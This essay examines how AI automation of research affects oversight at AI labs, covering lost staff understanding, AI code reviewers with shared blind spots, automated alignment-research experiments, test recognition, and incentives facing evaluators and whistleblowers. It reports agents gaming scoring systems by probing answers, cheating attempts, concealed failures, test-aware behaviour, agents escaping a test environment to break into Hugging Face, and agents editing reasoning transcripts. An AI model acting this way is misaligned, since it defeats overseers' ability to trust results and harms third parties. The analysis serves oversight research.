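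These accounts are good evidence that the problem exists, since they come from people with first-hand experience, and both companies would probably rather have staff who understand their work. They don't show how common the problem is, because Anthropic chose which quotations to publish and Selsam was arguing for taking AI risk more seriously. Engineers also had days when everything broke for no obvious reason long before they had agents, and few people at a large company understood the whole codebase.

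People aren't always good judges of their own work. METR found that developers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. People may be better at noticing when they haven't learned something. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI group rated their own learning lower than the other group, and they did score lower on the quiz. Some participants said they felt "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked.

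Most importantly, neither the anecdotes nor the labs' published figures show whether any serious error got through because somebody no longer understood the work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI measures how well its staff understand their research. The closest substitute is how often people step in to correct an agent, but they might do so because they have read the code and found a flaw, or just because the program crashed. The drop in review comments per line in open-source projects fits the staff's accounts, but it doesn't measure understanding.

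### The comparison with compilers

Staff probably won't miss some of this lost knowledge. Early programmers wrote machine code, the basic instructions that a processor carries out. Later they wrote in more readable languages and used compilers to translate their programs into machine code. Most programmers eventually stopped reading machine code and lost the skill, but this gave them time to think about design, and they went on to build much larger and better software. Researchers who stop reading code might likewise learn to understand their experiments at a higher level.

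This is surely right for some kinds of knowledge. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) argues that how much understanding is adequate depends on who needs it, what they need to understand and why. Lin and colleagues don't expect engineers to remember syntax, and Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz because anyone can quickly fix syntax errors by searching or asking an AI.

Programmers can ignore machine code only because compilers are reliable and are given precise instructions. A compiler almost always produces machine code that does what the original program specifies. When it doesn't, the same fault is likely to affect many other programs, so somebody will probably find it. A few specialists can maintain the compiler for everyone. The instructions are precise because the rules of the programming language determine what the original program should do. A programmer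 who understands that program can usually predict how the compiled version will behave.

Instructions to an agent rarely specify every decision. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out whether a new mix of training data improves a model's reasoning. The agent has to choose the tests, how many models to train, and what to do about training runs that crash. If it leaves out the crashed runs, and with the new data the runs that crash are the ones that were going badly, the new data will look better than it is. The agent has followed its instructions and its code works as intended, but a researcher who reads only the request and a short summary could easily miss the problem. To find it, someone would have to look at the code or the logs, and know enough about experiments to wonder what happened to the missing runs.

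Each project also has its own code, so a few specialists can't check it on everyone's behalf as they can with a compiler.

Better agents would make fewer mistakes, and they might list the choices they had made or ask about the ones that matter. But the researcher would still have to know enough to answer. An agent's account of its own work may also be wrong, which programmers have rarely had to worry about with compilers. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures or gave reasons for their actions that were not the real ones.

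The comparison works best when people can define success exactly and check it easily. Anthropic's speed test for training code comes close. If its correctness checks cover everything that matters, nobody needs to understand how the faster code works. Mathematical proofs that a computer can check are an even better example, because a reader who trusts the checker only has to understand what the theorem states.

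Oversight staff often have no such specification. They have to decide whether a test measures the right thing, or whether a strange result is a bug or a discovery. For these decisions they need to know many of the details, because they can't tell in advance which ones will matter.

A research director may be a better comparison than a compiler. Directors often haven't run an experiment for years, and many are still excellent judges of other people's results. But most ran plenty of experiments earlier in their careers, and they can question colleagues who know the details. If agents run the experiments and also do the work that used to train beginners, future directors may have neither advantage.

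Lost knowledge is easier to recover if the code is easy to read. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but is now about as good, including in how easily another engineer can understand it and build on it. Shen and Tamkin's results are also slightly encouraging, since the AI group was closest to the other group on questions about reading code. It was furthest behind on working out why code had failed, which engineers need to do when an agent's work goes wrong.

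## When AI does the evaluation and safety work

An engineer who can't find the fault in an agent's work can ask another AI to look for it. Labs now use AI for at least part of five oversight tasks.

| Task | What the AI receives | What it produces | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing code | A proposed change | A list of suspected bugs and security flaws | What to build, and whether to accept the change |
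| Running and grading evaluations | A model to question, or its answers and a marking guide | A score | What to test, and which score is good enough |
| Reading logs | Transcripts of conversations or agents' work | Flags, with a priority for each | Which flags to investigate, and what to do about them |
| Drafting assessments | The plan and code of an experiment | A written account of the method | Whether the evidence supports a conclusion about risk |
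| Alignment research | A problem, some starting code and a way to score solutions | Methods and their scores | Which problems matter, and whether the score measures them |

### Code, grades and logs

Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer, which uses Claude, on past bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. It found that Claude would have stopped about a third of them from reaching users if it had reviewed every change. The company's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so each one Claude caught would have been an improvement on their review.

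However, the result is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not give the number of false alarms, and a reviewer that flagged every change would have caught every bug. The test also covers only bugs that caused an incident. A bug that distorts an experiment without anyone noticing may never cause one, and nobody knows whether Claude would catch a third of those.

AI can also run an evaluation from start to finish. Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, simulates multi-turn conversations to try to provoke a model into misbehaving. This lets a lab test many more situations than its staff could write and act out by hand.

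Labs have little choice but to use software to read logs. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the company searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models had reached the open internet. At five minutes per transcript, people would have needed about 20,000 working years to read all the transcripts.

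*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a way to review conversations with customers using less compute. After each response, Claude follows a short instruction to assess the conversation and report whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation and has to write only a few more words. Since June 2026, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

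Claude Fable 5's self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure how often two AI systems agree, and both could be wrong about the same conversation.

Even with a 1% false-positive rate, most flags can be false alarms. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a million conversations would produce 780 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. Staff would have to rely on Claude's priority scores to decide which flagged conversations to read.

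In these conversations, the user is the one suspected of misbehaviour. Using self-assessment to catch the model's own misbehaviour would be riskier, because a model that conceals misbehaviour could also assess itself falsely.

### The April 2026 experiment

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, its first attempt to have agents run an open-ended safety research project. The question was how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can supervise it. People may face a similar problem later, when they have to supervise models smarter than themselves.

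The strong model had to learn which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. It learned from the answers of a model about an eighth of its size, which were often wrong. Wen and colleagues scored each training method by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (*trained* − *weak*) / (*ceiling* − *weak*).

Here *weak* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *trained* is the strong model's accuracy after learning from that teacher, and *ceiling* is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means the trained model is right 64.6% of the time, and a PGR of 0.97 means it is right 79.4% of the time.

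Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost roughly $18,000 in computing and model use, or about $22 an hour.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and shared its findings and code with the others. The agents came up with hypotheses, designed the experiments and analysed the results. People had chosen the problem, built the scoring system and given each agent a different broad starting direction. Agents without assigned directions did worse and soon converged on a few similar ideas.

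The comparison favours the agents somewhat. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. But at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in a later study, 800 hours of human work would have cost $120,000 in wages alone.

The agents' methods worked less well on new types of data. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, quotes the company's figures for the best method, which had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The code figure was still twice the human baseline. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on code.

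Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect this was partly because they had tried only a crude way of reading the model's preferences. The method, which had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, was also not the agents' best. Wen and colleagues think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data on which the agents found them, though one failed attempt doesn't show that the ideas are useless at scale.

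The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could do well without any supervision from the weak model. On code, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some agents extracted correct answers from the scoring system by submitting the same predictions twice with a single answer changed and checking which version scored higher.

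Limiting the number of submissions did not solve this, because unless the limit was extremely tight, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. Wen and colleagues concluded that researchers should check agents' ideas on entirely separate datasets. The agents therefore took over the work of proposing and running experiments, but people had the harder job of designing a test that many agents working nonstop could not cheat.

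Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' ideas, and checking them took far less time than coming up with them would have. They expect this to change if labs train agents only to get good results, because the agents may then find methods that work for reasons nobody can follow.

### Ten failures with known tests

Other projects have given agents narrower problems. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that repairs safety failures in a model with minimal human help. The agent reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and one type of jailbreak.

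*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on ten alignment problems, including deception, privacy violations and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find ways of retraining a small model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes on one chip.

The design addressed several weaknesses that the April agents had exploited. The agents had to improve scores on three to five tests at once and never saw the test questions. Their overall score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if the score on any one test fails to improve. Another test was hidden from them completely, and the system rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

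The top method for each of the ten problems also improved results on the hidden test. The gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger, and Petri detected less of the bad behaviour in almost every comparison. Using several tests was essential. In one example from *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant* (2026), an analysis of the study, agents optimised against only one test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents or web pages. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that test but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third.

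For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%. But the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' best result came from roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. They suggest that people build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

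Starting from a human idea helped the agents in April but not in August, possibly because all the August agents first read a survey of earlier research.

Before seeing any results, each agent also had to write a short paper explaining its method and its reasons for trying it, and could not change the paper afterwards. One AI monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test data. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the paper left out anything important. This is a sensible defence against agents that invent an explanation after the fact. But the agents made 1,601 proposals, and at 20 minutes per paper, a person would need 13 working weeks to read them all.

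AI monitors also searched the records of all 1,601 attempts and confirmed 39 cases of attempted cheating. Most often, an agent had resubmitted the same code hoping for a luckier score. The reported results include none of the cheating methods. The true number of cases could be higher, because the monitors relied partly on the agents' written reasoning. Opus 4.8 still tended to reveal its intentions there, but the researchers warn that future models may not.

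The check on general abilities also had gaps. It passed some methods even though the model's instruction-following score had fallen by 9.5 to 12 percentage points, because the samples were too small to confirm that the drop was real.

Another version of the paper has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which fits the evidence better. The agents could improve on these ten problems because other people had already worked out how to measure them.

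### When reviewers miss the same faults

Many of these systems use one AI model to check another, often from the same company. This helps less when both models make the same mistakes.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 1%. But if they have similar blind spots, a fault that escapes one is likely to escape the other. When each reviewer misses a fraction *p* of faults, the chance that both miss a particular fault is

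P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both reviewers always miss the same faults. The first term is the chance that both would miss the fault if their misses were independent, and the second is what shared blind spots add. With *p* at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, the chance that both miss it is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%.

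| Correlation between misses | Faults both reviewers miss | Share of one reviewer's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 23% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A weak reviewer with different blind spots can be as useful as a strong one with the same blind spots. If the reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, adding a second reviewer who misses 10% of faults is no better than adding an independent one who misses 55%. An engineer who is much worse than Claude at finding bugs could still be worth having if they notice bugs that Claude misses.

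Anthropic's test of its code reviewer isn't enough to determine the correlation between the bugs people miss and the bugs Claude misses. Claude caught a third of the bugs that people had missed. If people and Claude each miss 10% of all bugs, the correlation is about 0.63. If Claude instead misses two thirds of all bugs, the correlation is zero. To find out, Anthropic would need to know what share of all bugs Claude misses, including the ones that people catch.

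There is better evidence that AI models share errors with one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, which suggests that the errors better models still make may be more alike. This measure differs from ρ, so it can't show how many faults two AI reviewers would both miss.

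Using a different kind of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how well language models and a cheaper, faster type of AI judge grade work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of these cheaper judges, even at higher effort settings. Some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human graders rather than AI mistakes.

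People share blind spots too, especially if they trained together or work on the same team. But *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI outputs may be more alike than human ones, because models share training data, training methods and sometimes the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). Anthropic has more reason than most to worry about this, since Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, reviews that code and monitors the agents that produce it.

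Shared errors can also make a safety assessment overconfident, even if each piece of research in it is sound. Suppose a risk report relies on five tests, each with a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000. If the same AI designed all five, and there is a 5% chance that it built the same fatal flaw into each, that chance rises to at least 1 in 20. A reader who saw five reassuring results could not tell which case applied.

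### Claude as a judge of Claude

The same concern applies to Anthropic's index of the share of its research that AI leads, which had reached 26% by August. Claude helped rate the work, so the index depends partly on a model's ratings of its own and its predecessors' contributions.

Claude might overstate its contribution by taking credit for ideas a researcher suggested in conversation, or understate it by overlooking its influence on a decision a person announced. If Anthropic changed the rating model between measurements, some of the rise could come from the new rater rather than a change in the work.

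Anthropic's study of research detours included a check that its Claude judge doesn't always favour Claude. But Claude was also the judge in that check, so it is weaker evidence about subtler mistakes than a comparison with human judges would be.

Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators monitor the index's figures. They would not need to repeat all the ratings, because a random sample of 400 pieces of work is enough to estimate the AI-led share to within about four percentage points. At ten minutes each, one person could rate the sample in less than two weeks. Measuring a share near 26% is much easier than looking for rare harmful actions by agents, because a small sample is enough. The evaluators would still have to agree with Anthropic on what counts as AI-led work.

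### Models that recognise tests

Evaluations rely on a model behaving the same way during a test as it would at other times. A model that can recognise a test might behave well only while it is being tested.

Safety tests can understate how often a model misbehaves if the model recognises that it is being tested. If a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary situations, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, testers will see it misbehave in only 0.1% of tests. AI can run ten times as many tests, but if the model recognises the new ones just as often, the estimate will become more precise and still be a tenth of the true rate. Tests written by AI might also be easier to recognise if they resemble one another.

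Daniel Selsam has said that people can no longer find out how OpenAI's models behave when the models think nobody is watching. His statement is first-hand testimony that this is already a problem, but it does not show how often the problem occurs.

Reading the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test is a partial solution. In October 2025, METR reviewed a pilot risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR generally found the report clear and reasonably complete, but did not think Anthropic's argument covered simple reasoning about misaligned goals or about whether the model was being tested. It therefore thought the report might be overconfident about how reliably people could monitor the model.

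METR's objection seems right, because suspecting a test takes very little reasoning. An agent may need many written steps to sabotage a large software project without getting caught, but it could notice, without writing anything down, that a company's name looks made up. METR was discussing what Opus 4 might be able to conceal, and did not show that the model had concealed anything.

Opus 4 is also an old model. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

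### Can safety research keep pace?

Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents automation as a way for safety research to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. The experiments give this some support. Agents are cheap, can work in parallel, and have improved on what experienced people proposed for several real safety problems. Wen and colleagues say alignment has far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. If agents took over the well-defined problems, researchers could spend their time on vaguer and riskier ones.

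The main difficulty is giving agents a way to tell whether they are succeeding. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had public tests, and contrasted them with harder ones such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. No existing test could show an agent that it had solved that problem, because a model that had learned to give convincing answers might look the same as one that had become honest.

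*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that agents could mislead people on such problems without intending to. Training tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers catch and leave the ones they don't. For example, suppose an agent makes 90 obvious mistakes and 10 subtle ones, and its reviewers catch only the obvious ones. If training then eliminates every mistake they caught, only the 10 subtle ones will remain, and the agent will look perfect to its reviewers.

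According to the paper, agents are also likely to make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, and to offer solutions that rely on arguments people can't evaluate. Experienced reviewers might then look for the wrong things. The paper concludes that labs must find ways to train agents to do these hard-to-check tasks reliably.

Benchmarks can also mislead in capabilities research, but a training method that fails to make a model more capable will usually produce disappointing scores or a product that customers don't like. A failed safety method can produce excellent scores and a well-behaved product until the model is used in a situation that nobody tested.

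This difference could make safety research fall behind capabilities research even if automation speeds up both. Suppose people must still do 60% of safety work and 30% of capabilities work at the old speed, while agents do the rest ten times as fast. The formula used earlier for review as a speed limit then gives a speedup of about 1.6 times for safety research and 2.7 times for capabilities research. These shares are invented, but safety would fall behind whenever it has the larger share of work that agents can't do.

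Wen and colleagues are more hopeful. They think a general solution to their weak-to-strong problem would let people train agents for tasks without a clear score, so progress on measurable problems could eventually help with less measurable ones. That is possible, but the method they tried on a production model made no detectable difference, and the agents' best methods worked unevenly even on new data.

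For now, a lab that wants safety research to keep pace with capabilities research would probably have to give it a growing share of its staff as well as more agents. In the example, if output rises in proportion to staff, safety would need about 1.7 times as many researchers to keep up with a capabilities team that stayed the same size.

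## What oversight staff and labs are rewarded for

Extra safety researchers would help only if they and the lab had enough incentive to check carefully. Better AI agents can weaken that incentive even while the number of faults goes up.

### Why each check looks less worthwhile

Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a month, 2% of which contain a serious fault. It then adopts agents, which raise its output eightfold and cut the fault rate to 0.5%.

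| | Before agents | After agents |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per month | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Share with a serious fault | 2% | 0.5% |
| Faulty changes per month | 20 | 40 |
| Changes to read for each fault found | 50 | 200 |
| Hours to review every change, at 30 minutes each | 500 | 4,000 |
| Hours of review for each fault found | 25 | 100 |

The agents are four times as reliable as the people were, yet the team has twice as many faults to find. An individual reviewer will notice that finding one fault now takes two and a half weeks of full-time reading, but probably won't notice that the total number of faults has risen. After a few months of finding faults so rarely, many people would start to skim.

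Their manager might even approve. If reviewers catch every fault they look at, a check pays for itself when

*pL* > *c*.

Here *p* is the chance that a change is faulty, *L* is what the fault would cost the lab, and *c* is the cost of the check. At $150 an hour, a half-hour check costs $75. Before agents, checking everything made sense if the average fault cost more than $3,750. With agents, the average has to exceed $15,000. So if the average fault costs $10,000, the lab was right to check everything before and would now save money by checking nothing. It would let through faults costing $400,000 a month but save $600,000 in reviewing.

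That reasoning is fine if all faults cost about the same, which is unlikely in AI research. If one fault in 1,000 costs $100 million, the average cost of a fault rises to about $110,000, and each check is worth $550, seven times what it costs. But with 40 faults a month, a fault that expensive turns up about once every two years. A manager who estimates the average from the last six months will probably miss it and cut the reviews.

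The lab also has less reason to take harm to others into account. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Hugging Face had no say in how carefully OpenAI monitored its agents.

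Reviewers can do better if they know which changes to check. If 10% of the changes contain 80% of the faults, the team can read those 800 changes in 400 hours and find 32 of the 40 faults. The team would then spend less time on review than it did before agents, and find more faults per hour. But someone has to pick out the right 10%, and with 8,000 changes a month, that would probably be an AI.

Companies also tend to reward output, because it is easier to count than prevented faults. At the software company that doubled its output, the chief technology officer's target was for merged changes. Spending an extra hour reading a colleague's code did not help a developer merge their own changes.

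### Release dates

An evaluator faces a similar problem when an ambiguous result comes in a week before launch and would take three weeks to investigate properly. If they ask for the time, the delay is certain and everyone knows who caused it. If they let it go, the model will most likely turn out to be fine, and even if it doesn't, the harm may be hard to trace back to that result.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and described this kind of pressure in an essay for *The Atlantic*. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson spent three and a half years at the company and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, an average of one every three and a half months. He argues that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replied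 that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, objects to the company's method rather than to carelessness among its staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". But he argues that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", and that the errors do more damage as models become more capable. In an interview described in Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, he called the company's culture broken.

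This is one person's account, but few people were better placed to see how safety work fits into a launch. It is evidence of pressure from release dates, which would exist without automation. Automation could add to that pressure if models improve faster and launches come closer together.

Longer-term goals can have the same effect. OpenAI, for example, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In a post reporting progress towards that target, OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, as Fortune (2026) highlighted, and it gives no date for finding out. OpenAI also writes that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something it should pursue. Still, the capability target is the only one staff can use to check whether they are on schedule.

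### Depending on the model under review

Evaluators often use the same models they evaluate. Anthropic's researchers, for example, believe that Mythos Preview has made them far more productive. An evaluator who found such a model too dangerous for internal use would take it away from their colleagues and themselves. Even an honest evaluator may therefore want somewhat stronger evidence to conclude that a model is too dangerous than to conclude that it is safe enough to use.

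Labs also ask models to help judge the evidence. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Claude may well be a useful extra reader, since it can read a very long report quickly and point out gaps in the argument. Staff can check any objections it raises. Its approval is worth much less, because a deceptive model would also approve the report, and an honest one might share the blind spots of the Claude models that helped produce the evidence.

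The investigation of the Hugging Face incident showed how unreliable such tools can be. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports on a briefing by two GovAI researchers. Alan Chan, lead author of the paper that defines the oversight gap, called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". Sam Manning said the agents had been trying to hide what they had done by modifying the transcripts of their reasoning. An investigator with a deadline may have to use an unreliable tool anyway, because nothing else can review the records in time.

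### A lab that judges its own models

A lab that decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold has a stake in the answer. METR's reviews of two Anthropic risk reports are the best public evidence of how this conflict of interest works in practice.

The February 2026 report argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Much of the argument relied on a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's framing, size and coarseness, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

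One answer matters in a small survey. If a lab asks 20 employees whether a model could replace a colleague and none says yes, the true share among all staff could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Mistakenly counting a missing answer as a "no" makes a weak result look slightly stronger, in the direction that suits the lab. Anthropic's single miscount could easily have been an accident.

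METR also thought the report's argument focused on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could replace researchers. By November, Anthropic said it had met the part of the threshold that covers such a speedup.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but for different reasons. It relied on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key area of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. Anthropic responded by planning changes to the public report, so the criticism had some effect. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relies substantially on evidence the public can't see, including Anthropic's internal tests of research ability and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

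Another problem was that the August report's public version differed from the private one that METR read, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it also stated that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

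METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It judged that the report understated the acceleration. METR still agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low.

Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate but left out how uncertain that estimate was. No method of measuring AI progress can distinguish 1.97 from 2, the threshold. METR's November estimate had a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. With evidence this imprecise, an honest lab could conclude either that the threshold had been reached or that it hadn't, so it matters a good deal who decides.

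The definition of the threshold leaves further room for judgement. Cotra explains that Anthropic compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Someone has to decide when AI began to contribute much and which earlier period counts as sustained. The lab can also revise the threshold, and the August report describes one update.

Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR published its assessment. Anthropic said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This wording let it announce the crossing without withdrawing what it had written in August. Given the timing, METR's assessment may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic could also have had new internal evidence.

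A lab will find it easier to admit crossing a threshold if the admission has only minor consequences. Before Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause, crossing a threshold could have been very expensive. The current policy mainly adds reporting and, in some cases, outside review. This probably makes Anthropic's statements about its models more candid, but the statements also give readers less protection.

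Outside reviewers aren't fully independent of the lab's incentives either. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes after seeing the company's comments. But a reviewer who knows about the veto may choose milder words from the start, which a list of redactions wouldn't show.

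Anthropic said its redactions to METR's November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a sensible reason, and it applies especially to research automation, because the best evidence that AI is speeding up research is a detailed account of how, which competitors would want to read. The public is therefore likely to see the least evidence on the threshold that depends most on the lab's judgement.

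In Gioino's article, Chan makes a broader criticism of self-assessment. Labs sometimes run models internally without the safeguards they use on public versions, so their published evaluations may not reflect how they actually use the models. OpenAI said it had deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. This can be reasonable, because a filter that blocks hacking would also hide how well a model can hack. But the people measuring the danger are then also creating some of it, and a report on the safeguarded public model won't show that.

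### How much a lab needs its staff

Staff who disagree with a lab's judgement can object, and the lab has more reason to listen if it can't easily replace them. Automation could reduce this leverage.

Greenblatt's rule of thumb, in which the pace of research depends on labour to the power 0.55, gives a rough estimate of how much a lab's research would slow if staff left. If people did all the work and a tenth of the researchers walked out, research would slow by about 6%. The same walkout would slow it by only about 1% if agents did four fifths of the work and could carry on without the people who left.

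But agents may not be able to carry on alone. If each researcher directs a group of agents that nobody else understands, their work stops when the researcher leaves. The slowdown is then 6% again, and the lab loses more research in absolute terms than it would have before, because it now gets much more done. So automation can increase staff leverage if agents depend on researchers, though it reduces leverage if agents replace them. OpenAI's agents still need a lot of steering, so labs probably still depend quite a lot on their researchers.

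Even before automation, oversight staff have less leverage than the staff who train models. The next model may be late if someone who trains models leaves, but it may come out sooner if an evaluator leaves, unless the lab's policy requires the evaluation. Evaluators therefore get much of their influence from rules, the lab's reputation and colleagues in other teams who would take their side. If those colleagues became easier to replace, evaluators would lose influence even if nobody had automated evaluation.

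A lab that needs far fewer researchers also has fewer people who might object to a reckless project, which is why Chan and colleagues worry about such labs. If a project needs 200 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing or alerting someone outside, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will. If agents reduce the team to ten people, the chance falls to about 10%. Agents might object as well, but that would depend on how the lab had trained them.

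Real employees influence one another, so these percentages are only an illustration. A small team may also include the most senior people, whose objections carry more weight. But a small team is less likely to include anyone willing to speak up.

### Speaking up and leaving

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covered it alongside reports of models escaping from internal tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. The letter shows that many employees were willing to disagree publicly with the current pace. They may have appealed to a government because they thought no lab would slow down alone. In September Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down, though this doesn't show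 that the letter persuaded him.

Some people have left instead, including Jacob Coxon, who worked on training new models and resigned from Anthropic in September after three years there and at OpenAI. PBS reports that he thought the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake.

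Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep), according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Shares give every employee who holds them a reason to want a successful launch, including the people who decide whether the model is safe to launch. Unvested shares also make it expensive to resign in protest. Shares may make people more careful, since a disaster could wipe out their value. But an evaluator usually has to weigh a small chance of a disaster against the near certainty that a delay would be unwelcome.

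OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is harder to interpret. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed the first report on October 1 that the three had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. On October 9, OpenAI said it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

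The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. ABC News reports that Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

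Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published details. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and a researcher can break a reasonable rule with good intentions. But the researchers' worry about a chilling effect doesn't depend on who is right. Other employees now know that dealing with an outside evaluator can end in dismissal, but not exactly what these three did wrong, so their safest response is to tell evaluators less. That would be a serious problem for embedded evaluators, who depend on staff talking to them freely.

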